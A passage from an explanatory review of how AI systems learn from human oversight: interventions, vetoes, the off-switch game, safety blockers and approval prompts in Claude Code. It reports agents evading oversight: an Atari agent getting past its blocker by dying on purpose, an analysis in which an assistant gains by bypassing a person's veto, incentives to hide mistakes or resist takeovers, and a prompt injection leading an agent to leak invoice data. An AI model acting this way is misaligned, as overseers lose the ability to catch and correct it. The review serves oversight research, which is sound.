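ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of parameters, H the length of a run, T the number of rounds, k the steepness of the curve at zero, and ε_D the smallest difference in average performance that comparisons between batches of D runs can reliably detect. Halving the error from voting takes 16 times as many votes. The number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which would be very expensive for a language model with billions of them.

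Zhang and Ying tested the algorithm on two simulated robots controlled by small networks, with simulated preferences and one comparison per round. The closest competitor, ZPG, uses the same random changes but estimates the size of each improvement by assuming the Bradley–Terry curve. The table shows the average final scores.

| Robot and true curve | ZPG | Sign-SZPO |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Bradley–Terry | 1,734 | 1,589 |
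| HalfCheetah, straight line | 1,346 | 1,542 |
| Hopper, Bradley–Terry | 3,079 | 3,055 |
| Hopper, straight line | 2,831 | 3,006 |

Using the sizes helped a little when the assumed curve was right, but keeping only the sign did better when the curve was wrong, though the confidence intervals for Hopper overlap. Both methods did far better than training a reward model first.

People must lean towards the better option, just as J must be positive. If evaluators find the worse version more persuasive, a larger vote makes the wrong step more likely. A vote can also favour the worse version when every individual comparison is right. Suppose a new version of a robot's controller scores 1 point higher in 90% of runs but crashes in the other 10% and loses 20 points. It is worse by 1.1 points on average, yet it wins nine out of ten comparisons between single runs. Comparing large batches would expose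 the crashes, but Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may struggle to judge a large batch as a whole.

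## Learning from when a person intervenes and not from what they do

A person who supervises a robot can take over the controls when something goes wrong. When they take over shows that they objected to what the robot was doing, much like a thumbs down on the last few moments of its behaviour. What they do while in control, the correction, is a short demonstration of an alternative. Early methods of learning from interventions used the correction and mostly discarded the timing, while several newer ones use the timing and either discard the correction or give it less weight.

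### Imitating the correction

A robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The simplest way to train one is behavioural cloning, which teaches the policy to copy what an expert did. But a small mistake can take the robot somewhere the expert never went, where it is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the effect of these mistakes. If a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the situations the expert meets, and the penalty at each step is at most 1, then over T steps the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε.

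Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy, sometimes letting the expert choose the action.
2. Ask the expert what they would have done in every situation the robot reached.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data and retrain.

After enough rounds, the best of the resulting policies satisfies

cost of policy ≤ cost of expert + uTε + a constant,

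where ε now measures disagreement in situations that the robot itself reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert acts from then on. With 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.001, the bound for cloning allows an extra cost of 1,000, which means failing at every step. If u is 2, DAgger's bound allows an extra cost of 2 plus the constant.

The expert's own cost is on the right-hand side, so the guarantee gets weaker as the expert gets worse, and a robot that perfectly copies a clumsy person will also be clumsy.

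DAgger also asks people to say how they would steer a car that doesn't respond to their steering, which makes their answers worse. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the expert take over instead. The policy drives until the expert thinks the car is in danger. The expert then steers it back to safety and returns control, and the method records only the expert's actions during this recovery. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles. In simulation, as expert labels accumulated, the car's collisions and road departures fell faster and more steadily than with DAgger or cloning.

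HG-DAgger uses the timing of takeovers only to estimate when the finished policy is likely to be unreliable. Training uses neither the timing nor anything the robot did before the takeover. Kelly and colleagues also warn that the method is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly spot and react to danger.

### Early work on disengagements

Companies that test self-driving vehicles already record each disengagement, when a safety driver switches off the automatic system. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used disengagements to train a real car to follow a lane from camera images, rewarding it for the distance it travelled before the driver took control.

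In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) collected 1,926 disengagements while a small wheeled robot covered 17.4 km of pavement. They trained a network to predict when a person would disengage the robot, given a camera image and a planned series of steering commands. The robot then chose the commands with the lowest predicted risk of disengagement. On 2.3 km of new pavement, it averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements, compared with 13.4 metres for behavioural cloning.

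They also trained their own version of Kendall and colleagues' method on the same data, with a reward of −1 for each disengagement and 0 otherwise. That version averaged only 2.0 metres. Both learners had the same record of when people intervened, so how a learner uses that record can matter as much as having it.

### RLIF step by step

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that noticing a mistake is often easier than fixing it. A safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. The driver is right to intervene, but copying the driver teaches the car to brake hard at the last moment, when it should have avoided the situation altogether.

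Their method, reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, repeats the following steps:

1. Train the policy by reinforcement learning on all the data collected so far.
2. Run the policy while the expert watches.
3. If the expert intervenes at step t, give step t − 1 a reward of −1.
4. If the expert doesn't intervene at step t, give step t − 1 a reward of 0.
5. Add all the new steps to the data and return to the first step.

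There is no other reward, so the policy is trained only to avoid interventions. Reinforcement learning can also trace a penalty back to earlier actions, because it values each action by the rewards that follow, multiplying a reward k steps later by γᵏ. With γ at 0.99, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments, an action that leads to an intervention 30 steps later has a value of −0.74, while one that avoids interventions has a value of 0. The car can therefore learn to avoid the turn that led to the emergency, if it has sometimes tried a different one.

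RLIF still makes some use of the correction. The expert may keep control for a few steps, and RLIF stores those steps without a penalty. The learner can learn from them where the expert's actions lead, but it doesn't have to copy those actions.

### Experts who judge better than they act

Most of the experiments used simulated experts at several skill levels. A 20% expert earns 20% of a reference score of 100. The simulated overseer had two separate parts, a policy for making corrections and a value function Q for judging actions. It intervened with probability β when

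Q(expert's action) > Q(robot's action) + δ,

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. With β at about 0.95, it caught 95% of the actions it considered worse than the expert's by more than the margin δ and wrongly interrupted 5% of the others, which corresponds to a J of 0.9. The value function could come from a much better policy than the one making the corrections.

The table shows the average scores. The pen task required a robot hand to rotate a pen. The walker is a simulated robot with two legs, and the hopper is a simulated robot with one. Behavioural cloning used only the demonstrations that all the methods started with, so its score doesn't depend on the expert who intervened.

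| Task and expert | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90% expert | 88 | 43 | 73 | 54 |
| Pen, 10% expert | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Walker, 110% expert | 109 | 107 | 54 | 44 |
| Walker, 20% expert | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
| Hopper, 15% expert | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

RLIF's advantage over HG-DAgger was largest when the expert was poor. A bad expert's corrections made HG-DAgger worse than cloning, so in those cases it would have been better to ignore them. RLIF's performance also depended on when the expert intervened. Averaged over the three pen experts, intervening at random times reduced its score from 78 to 35. On the walker, random interventions did no harm with a good expert, probably because the data then contained so much of the expert's good behavior, but with the 20% expert the score fell to 19.

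Two features of the design favor RLIF. First, the starting demonstrations came from strong policies, with 50 runs for the pen and 10 for the walker. On the pen task with the 10% expert, RLIF's lead over cloning is smaller than the variation between runs. The demonstrations can't explain the walker result of 103, though. Second, HG-DAgger's expert intervened whenever the robot's action differed enough from its own, so a poor expert also intervened at the wrong times. RLIF's expert had the separate value function to help it decide when to intervene.

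In the walker experiment with the 20% expert, that value function came from a 110% policy. When Luo and colleagues replaced it with one from a 60% policy, the score fell from 103 to 67, and with one from a 10% policy it fell to 34, below cloning. RLIF is therefore still limited by the overseer's judgment, but not by their skill at the task. A person who can't drive well may still recognise bad driving, but the simulations assume this gap between judgment and skill and don't measure it in people.

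Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, it had learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm and succeeded in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds, it had learned to unfold a cloth and succeeded in 19 of 20. Twenty trials leave the true success rate uncertain, because a robot that succeeds 86% of the time would still succeed in all 20 about 5% of the time.

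### The suboptimality bound

Let V* be the value of the best possible policy under the true reward, V_exp the value of the expert's policy, and V_ref the value of the reference policy that the overseer judges by. Luo and colleagues prove that the policy RLIF learns falls short of V* by at most

min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ),

where ε measures how often the learned policy disagrees with the expert or the reference. Their corresponding bound for DAgger has only V* − V_exp in place of the minimum. They conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, although strictly speaking this compares two worst-case limits.

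The proof assumes that the overseer is right more often than wrong (β above 0.5) and that the expert's own behaviour would not trigger an intervention. The second assumption is restrictive because the overseer in the proof intervenes when the robot's action falls short of the reference policy's action, so an expert who never triggers an intervention must act almost as well as the reference. In the simulations, the robot only had to match the expert's action. The proof puts the learned policy within δε/(1 − γ) of both the expert and the reference, so the expert and the reference can differ by at most twice that amount. The theorem therefore hardly applies to a 20% expert who judges like a 110% one, which is where RLIF did best compared with HG-DAgger.

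### When real people intervene

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, asked eight people to supervise simulated robot arms on three tasks and scored the robots' actions with value functions from strong reference policies. Relative to the best available action, the robots' actions were about as good when people intervened as when they didn't. People tended to intervene when the estimated value had stopped rising or had fallen over the preceding steps. They were reacting to a lack of progress, which the rule in RLIF's simulations can't represent because it evaluates one action at a time.

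In a second study, four people supervised robots that learned by six methods, and RLIF failed to learn within the allotted number of steps. Luo and colleagues' success with the peg may have depended on easier conditions. An experienced operator supervised the arm, and each attempt lasted at most 50 steps, whereas one task in the second study took about 400. In a long task, the mistake that caused a stall may come many steps before the penalty at the end of the stall.

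Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a simulated overseer that usually intervenes when the value has risen by less than a set amount over the last k steps. The six methods ranked in the same order with this overseer as with real people. They had tuned the overseer on real interventions, so a better test would use other tasks and people.

### What the correction is worth

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, compared the two sources of information using 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot arm moving objects. They turned each intervention into two sets of comparisons. For the timing, they assumed that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in, so each moment was better than the one after it. For the correction, they assumed that the person's path was better than the robot's planned path at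 each of 30 matching points. They trained one value function on the timing comparisons and another on the correction comparisons.

The function trained on corrections was better at inferring where the person wanted the object to go. Its KL divergence from the correct answer was 0.07, compared with 0.16 for the function trained on timing. The function trained on timing was better at predicting when the person would intervene, with an average error of 0.94 seconds compared with 1.18. A function trained on both did well on both tests but wasn't significantly better than the better of the other two on either. Wang and Fitzgerald didn't use the value functions to train a robot.

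*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) similarly reports that the timing of a person's correction helped a robot infer their goal early in the correction, but added little when the robot had to learn precise constraints on the task. For example, an interruption can show that a robot is carrying a glass to the wrong shelf, but not how far from the edge to put it.

But real corrections are often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that they were worse than human demonstrations of the same tasks and often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. Their method, Q-OIL, therefore treats corrections as suggestions about what to try. It adds a small bonus for each step under human control to the reward for completing the task, and lightly trains the policy to imitate the correction.

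The bonus could teach the robot to make mistakes on purpose. If completing the task earns 1 point and a mistake leads to a 20-step takeover with a bonus of 0.5 per step, ordinary reinforcement learning would credit the mistake with about 9 points. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two value estimates. One uses only the task reward. The other adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of everything afterwards from the first estimate, so the steps that led to the takeover get no credit for the bonuses. When Teegavarapu and colleagues removed this separation, performance fell as they increased the bonus.

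On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best competing method, which combined imitation with reinforcement learning, never succeeded. When pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts, compared with three. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) trains a robot to imitate the person in situations where their corrections are reliable and to rely on its own value estimates elsewhere.

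### What non-intervention says

Most of the time, the overseer does not intervene. HG-DAgger discards these periods, and RLIF gives them a reward of 0. If a person intervenes at 1% of steps, each intervention provides up to 6.6 bits of information, and each step without one provides up to 0.014 bits. The 99 steps without an intervention in every 100 therefore provide up to about 1.4 bits in total, which is useful when interventions are scarce.

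The meaning of a quiet step depends on why the person didn't intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model this decision. A person can't see a robot's next action in advance, so they decide by comparing what they would do with what they expect the robot to do. In simplified form,

P(intervene) = Φ(Q(person's action) − average Q(expected robot action) − c),

where Q is the value of an action, Φ is the cumulative normal curve and c is the effort of intervening. Suppose a robot is moving quickly towards a glass jar. If the person's action is worth 3, the robot's expected action is worth 1 and c is 1, the person intervenes 84% of the time. If the jar is plastic and the person's action is worth only 1.5, the figure is 31%. Doing nothing therefore means that the expected mistake wasn't worth the effort of preventing, which is weaker than approval.

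MILE learns from when a person intervenes, what corrections they make, and the steps where they don't intervene. It assumes that people choose an action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's value, so the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. Korkmaz and Bıyık can then write the intervention formula using only the policy being trained and a second network that represents what the person expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both networks to predict when the person intervened, and also adjusts the policy to predict the person's corrections. Training on a step without an intervention makes the action the person expected from the robot more likely under the policy.

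With only 15 episodes of training, MILE did as well as or better than HG-DAgger, RLIF and three other methods on four simulated tasks. But the simulated people intervened according to MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage. In a more convincing test with a real person, a robot arm learned to put a block through a matching hole with 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the imitation methods barely improved. In a study with ten people, MILE's model also predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural network. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model uses only the current situation, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

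It also assumes that the person is watching. Suppose 10% of a robot's actions are bad, and an attentive overseer interrupts 90% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. Only 1.1% of the uninterrupted actions are then bad. If the overseer looks away half the time, the figure rises to 5.8%, and the data contain no sign of the change. Random lapses mainly slow learning, because they lower J without making it negative. If lapses always occur in the same situations, such as on long stretches of empty road, the learner gets no objections to learn from in those situations. Kahn and colleagues call constant monitoring tedious, and attention may also fade as a robot improves and people come to trust it.

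### Late interruptions and the wrong step

RLIF puts the penalty on the step just before the intervention. Luo and colleagues' robot arm took ten steps a second, so a person who needs half a second to react will penalize an action about five steps after the one they objected to. If the robot has already begun correcting itself, the penalty falls on the correction. Reinforcement learning can cope with a constant delay, because the original mistake still reliably leads to a penalty. Irregular delays make the link between mistake and penalty harder to learn. *GAINS* (2026) addresses this by estimating the whole range of returns that might follow an action, instead of only their average, and making the robot explore cautiously.

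Late interventions also make corrections less useful. An expert who takes the wheel just before the car hits a tree shows how to avoid the tree, but not how to stay on the road. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size, using a computer policy as the expert. The humanoid scored 4,165 when the expert intervened early, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 with a long delay.

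An earlier method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), marks the steps just before an intervention as bad and steps without one as good. When people react late, some of the steps marked as good contain the original mistake. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask people afterwards how late they were, on a four-point scale from "a minor mistake" to "already crashed". Suppose a driver let errors build up to level 3 before intervening. The stretch before the intervention must have been worse than any uninterrupted stretch in which the driver would have intervened at level 3 or earlier. But the stretch before a level 1 intervention can't be compared with an uninterrupted stretch in which the driver would have intervened only at level 3, because the driver may have let larger errors pass there. Their method uses the Bradley–Terry formula to learn a cost for each action from the valid comparisons, then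 trains the policy to keep this cost low while copying the corrections.

The table shows the results on a simulated motorway with human drivers as the experts.

| Method | Distance travelled | Runs ending in a crash or off the road |
|---|---|---|
| EIL | 130 | 100% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method, rough delay labels | 706 | 58% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method, drivers' own delay labels | 928 | 34% |

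The car trained with EIL drove fastest and crashed every time, because the method had treated too much dangerous driving as approved. The differences were smaller on the other tasks. On a roundabout, EIL and HG-DAgger each completed the task 61% of the time, compared with 72% for the new method, and at a road junction all the methods did about equally well. A rough answer about the delay takes little effort to give, and here it recovered much of the information that the timing alone had obscured.

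### Avoiding the interruption instead of the mistake

RLIF penalizes interventions, which happen only when the robot does something wrong and a person notices. Suppose one policy makes a mistake in 4% of its actions and the overseer catches 90% of them. Another makes a mistake in 10% of its actions, but the overseer catches only 30% of them because they are harder to notice. The first policy causes 3.6 interventions per 100 actions and the second causes 3.0, so the second scores better under RLIF. Discounting also favors policies that delay interventions. With γ at 0.99, postponing an intervention from 10 steps away to 100 reduces its discounted penalty from 0.90 to 0.37, even if the robot does nothing to fix the underlying problem.

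A robot could also avoid interventions by standing still, if the overseer tolerates it. Kendall and colleagues' car couldn't gain from this because its reward was the distance it drove, and Kahn and colleagues' robot controlled only its direction, so it couldn't choose to stop. The people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study tended to step in when progress stalled, which would also discourage a robot from standing still.

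None of these robot studies reports a policy that learned to hide its mistakes or resist a takeover, and their robots had few ways of doing either. The language models trained by Wen and colleagues had more freedom and learned to make wrong answers harder to spot. A capable system trained to avoid interventions would have a similar incentive to act when nobody is watching or to make takeovers harder.

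Whether such an incentive affects behaviour depends partly on the learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses what happens when a supervisor replaces an agent's chosen action with another. Some common reinforcement learning algorithms ignore the replacement, while others learn to avoid replacements that reduce their reward. Developers can therefore choose an algorithm that won't learn to get around interruptions. RLIF loses this protection because it penalises the agent for being interrupted. HG-DAgger doesn't reward avoiding takeovers, so it doesn't create this incentive, but it is still limited by the expert's skill.

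A falling intervention rate is weak evidence that a robot is improving, because the rate would also fall if the robot hid its mistakes or its overseer stopped paying attention. Luo and colleagues saw the rate fall as their robots learned, but they also measured success at the task separately, which can distinguish real improvement from these other causes. Kahn and colleagues measured only the distance between disengagements, the same signal they had trained on. A second reviewer who checks random recordings of uninterrupted behaviour could estimate how many mistakes the overseer misses.

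## Letting a person veto actions

A veto lets a person block an action that a system proposes, but not choose what the system does instead. The people supervising robots could take the controls and show a better way, but a person with only a veto answers yes or no. This answer is a binary label given before the action, so it can prevent harm directly as well as provide training data. It leaves out how good or bad the person thinks the action is, their reasons, and what they would have preferred. The system also controls what the person gets to judge, because it chooses the proposals.

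### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out when a system has reason to leave a person with this power. A robot is considering one action, worth U to the person. It is designed to maximise U but doesn't know what U is. It has three choices:

- Act at once, which is worth U.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

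Let π(U) be the chance that the person allows an action worth U, and let E stand for an average over the robot's beliefs about U. The value of waiting for the person's decision, compared with the best the robot can do without asking, is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational person allows the action exactly when U is at least zero. Waiting then keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with 0, so Δ is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could have either sign. The person's answer gives the sign of U but not its size, and the sign is enough to choose between acting and doing nothing.

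Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 6 − 8 = −2, so a system that can't ask should do nothing. A perfect veto stops all the bad cases and is worth 6. If the person errs at rate e on good and bad actions alike, the veto is worth

6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e,

which reaches zero when e is about 0.43. A person who errs 45% of the time approves good actions more often than bad ones, with a J of 0.1, but their veto is worth −0.3 because the bad actions do so much damage.

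The break-even point also depends on what the system would do without asking. If the action is good with probability 0.8, acting at once is worth 4 and allowing a veto is worth 8 − 12e, so asking is better only if the person errs less than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car can be fairly sure of what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

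Adults probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To represent this, the researchers let π(U) be a logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 10, the person in the first example allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and the veto is worth 3.4. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

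Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(correction).

Here π′ is how steeply the chance of permission rises with U, and a correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the gain from corrections being related to U, and the second is what the robot would expect to lose if they happened at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

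A robot that is less certain about U usually has more to gain from waiting. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot less certain than its evidence justified was less useful, and that the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. They also assume that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

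### Obedience to a fallible person

An obedient system repeats its overseer's mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives orders rather than vetoes and may disobey them. It estimates from past orders how much the person cares about each feature of an action, then takes the action that scores best on that estimate. They prove that if the robot's model of the person is right, the best such robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does equally well only if the person's orders are always optimal. In the long run, it obeys only the optimal orders. Its eventual advantage over an obedient robot is largest when the person is least reliable, but it also learns more slowly from such a person.

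This is judgmental bootstrapping applied to orders, and it likewise fails when the model leaves out something the person knows. Suppose a person orders a delivery robot to take the longer corridor because the floor of the shorter one is wet. A robot whose model has no feature for wet floors will treat the order as a mistake. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots that lacked features the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

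Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to do the same thing. With the right features and a maximum-likelihood estimate, it nearly always would. If the check fails too often, the robot stays obedient. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable.

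Obeying a mistaken veto is usually safer than obeying a mistaken order, because the system does nothing instead of doing something harmful. In the worked example, wrongly blocking the action misses a gain of 10, while wrongly allowing it causes a loss of 20. The system therefore has more reason to obey vetoes than orders, as long as doing nothing is safe.

### When the person sees only part of the situation

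The off-switch game assumes the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

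| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The overall average is then 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The person makes the same choices as before, but no longer blocks the legacy code that would have worked on version 1.0. So even a rational person with exactly the same goals as the assistant does better if the assistant sometimes bypasses the veto.

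Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In another version of the example, the person at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the assistant should always ask. Once the person sees the full number, the assistant should run one of its two kinds of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the person has fewer chances to veto the code. Letting the assistant send limited messages can also reduce how often it should ask.

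However, if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, always asking is again one of the best policies. In the file example, the assistant would only have to say whether the code was legacy or modern. The person could then block exactly the two bad combinations, for an average payoff of 2. The information in a request for approval can therefore matter as much as whether the system makes one.

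Garber and colleagues note that maximising the payoff isn't always desirable, because the payoff may leave out some of what the person cares about. Others doubt that uncertainty is a secure basis for deference. Neth objects in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that an AI system might not value learning, or might not be certain that the person's decision will reveal their real preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the original result applies only to a system that already tries to maximise a person's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving the system separate safety goals, such as keeping the off switch working, instead of relying on its uncertainty.

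Asking also takes up the person's time, which these games mostly don't count. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) subtracts one penalty when the system asks and another when the person oversees. With the stakes of the worked example, an action that is good 99% of the time is worth 9.7 without asking and 9.9 with a perfect veto. Asking is then worthwhile only if the penalty for the person's time is less than 0.2.

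### A blocker that imitates a person

One way to save the person's time is to train a classifier to make the same decisions. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this with agents learning to play Atari video games. Their method has three stages:

1. A person watches every frame of a slowed-down game and blocks any action that would cause a catastrophe. The agent receives a penalty for each blocked action, and a safe action replaces it.
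2. The researchers train a neural network, the blocker, to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the person would block it. They set its threshold low, so that it would rather stop a safe action than miss a dangerous one.
3. The blocker replaces the person for the rest of training and never stops watching.

Two of the researchers oversaw the agents for about 4.5 hours per game. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

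| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Agents that were heavily penalized for catastrophes but had no blocker never stopped causing them. In Pong, the agent periodically forgot the penalty for entering the forbidden zone and had to enter it again to relearn it. A penalty for interventions, like the one in RLIF, could have the same problem, whereas a blocker still works when the agent forgets.

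The blocker failed in Road Runner because the agent had an incentive to die. Dying at the right moment let it replay part of the first level, where points were easier to earn. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. The blocker didn't classify this as dangerous, probably because the position looked unlike its training examples. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting a few careless labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

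The method also becomes more expensive as agents become safer. The human time it needs is

time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

In Pong, the person overseeing the agent spent 0.8 seconds on each observation and saw one attempted catastrophe per 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a more complicated game, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year.

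A more recent system replaces the person with a language model that follows written rules, so it doesn't need thousands of examples of a person's vetoes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced an alternative in which a classifier checks each potentially risky action and blocks those that go beyond what the user authorised (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision.

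In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes doesn't give permission to overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic warned that people who carefully review every action might be less safe after switching to the classifier.

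### How often people approve

Few people review every action carefully. Anthropic reported in its March account that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) later put the figure at 97%. Each answer carries at most 0.37 bits of information at the first rate and 0.19 at the second. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, so an answer about a plan can carry up to 0.96 bits.

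A high approval rate can mean that reviewers are careless or that most commands are safe. If 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of all commands. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it only 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

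The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so people working on their own code might be more careful. Anthropic also makes the product that did better. But its analysis of real use showed a similar difference. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. People chose their own mode, though, and may have used the two for different kinds of work.

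Many users avoid the prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files.

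As users gain experience, they appear to stop approving each action and instead let Claude run, stepping in when something looks wrong. A February 2026 study by Anthropic, summarised in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupted Claude also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. This kind of oversight takes less attention, but an interruption may come after the harmful action. Part of the shift to automatic approval may also reflect people changing a cautious default setting, not only growing trust, according to the study's text as reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

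### What an approval shows

Approvals, like a robot's uninterrupted steps, are good evidence of safety only if the person is paying attention. Suppose 1% of commands are harmful, and a reviewer approves 97% of the safe ones but blocks only 13.6% of the harmful ones, as the testers did. An approval lowers the chance that a command is harmful only from 1% to 0.9%. The reviewer's J is about 0.11, and it would fall to 0.02 at the 5% catch rate seen late in long sessions. Such approvals would give a developer almost no useful information for training an agent.

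A rejection is more informative than an approval because it is rare and takes a deliberate choice. But it can mean that an action is dangerous, unnecessary or confusing, and the prompt doesn't record which. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish the work instead of growing trust. A system that learned from these approvals to ask less often could be responding to tiredness rather than a preference for fewer prompts.

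Asking people whether they were paying attention may not help much. In a study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants could describe times when they had overseen an agent less closely, but often hadn't noticed the lapse as it happened. Planting harmless test prompts, as Anthropic did, measures attention more directly.

### Harms a veto cannot reach

A veto can only stop actions that a system proposes. If an agent responsible for a server notices that the backups have stopped and does nothing, there is no action to veto. The off-switch game leaves out this problem because it gives inaction a value of zero, although doing nothing can be the most harmful choice.

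Other harms build up over steps that each look acceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

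Some harms also become visible only when it is too late to stop them. Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. In ordinary Pong, the mistake that loses a point may come hundreds of frames before the loss, so a person who waits until the ball is about to pass the paddle can't save the point by blocking an action.

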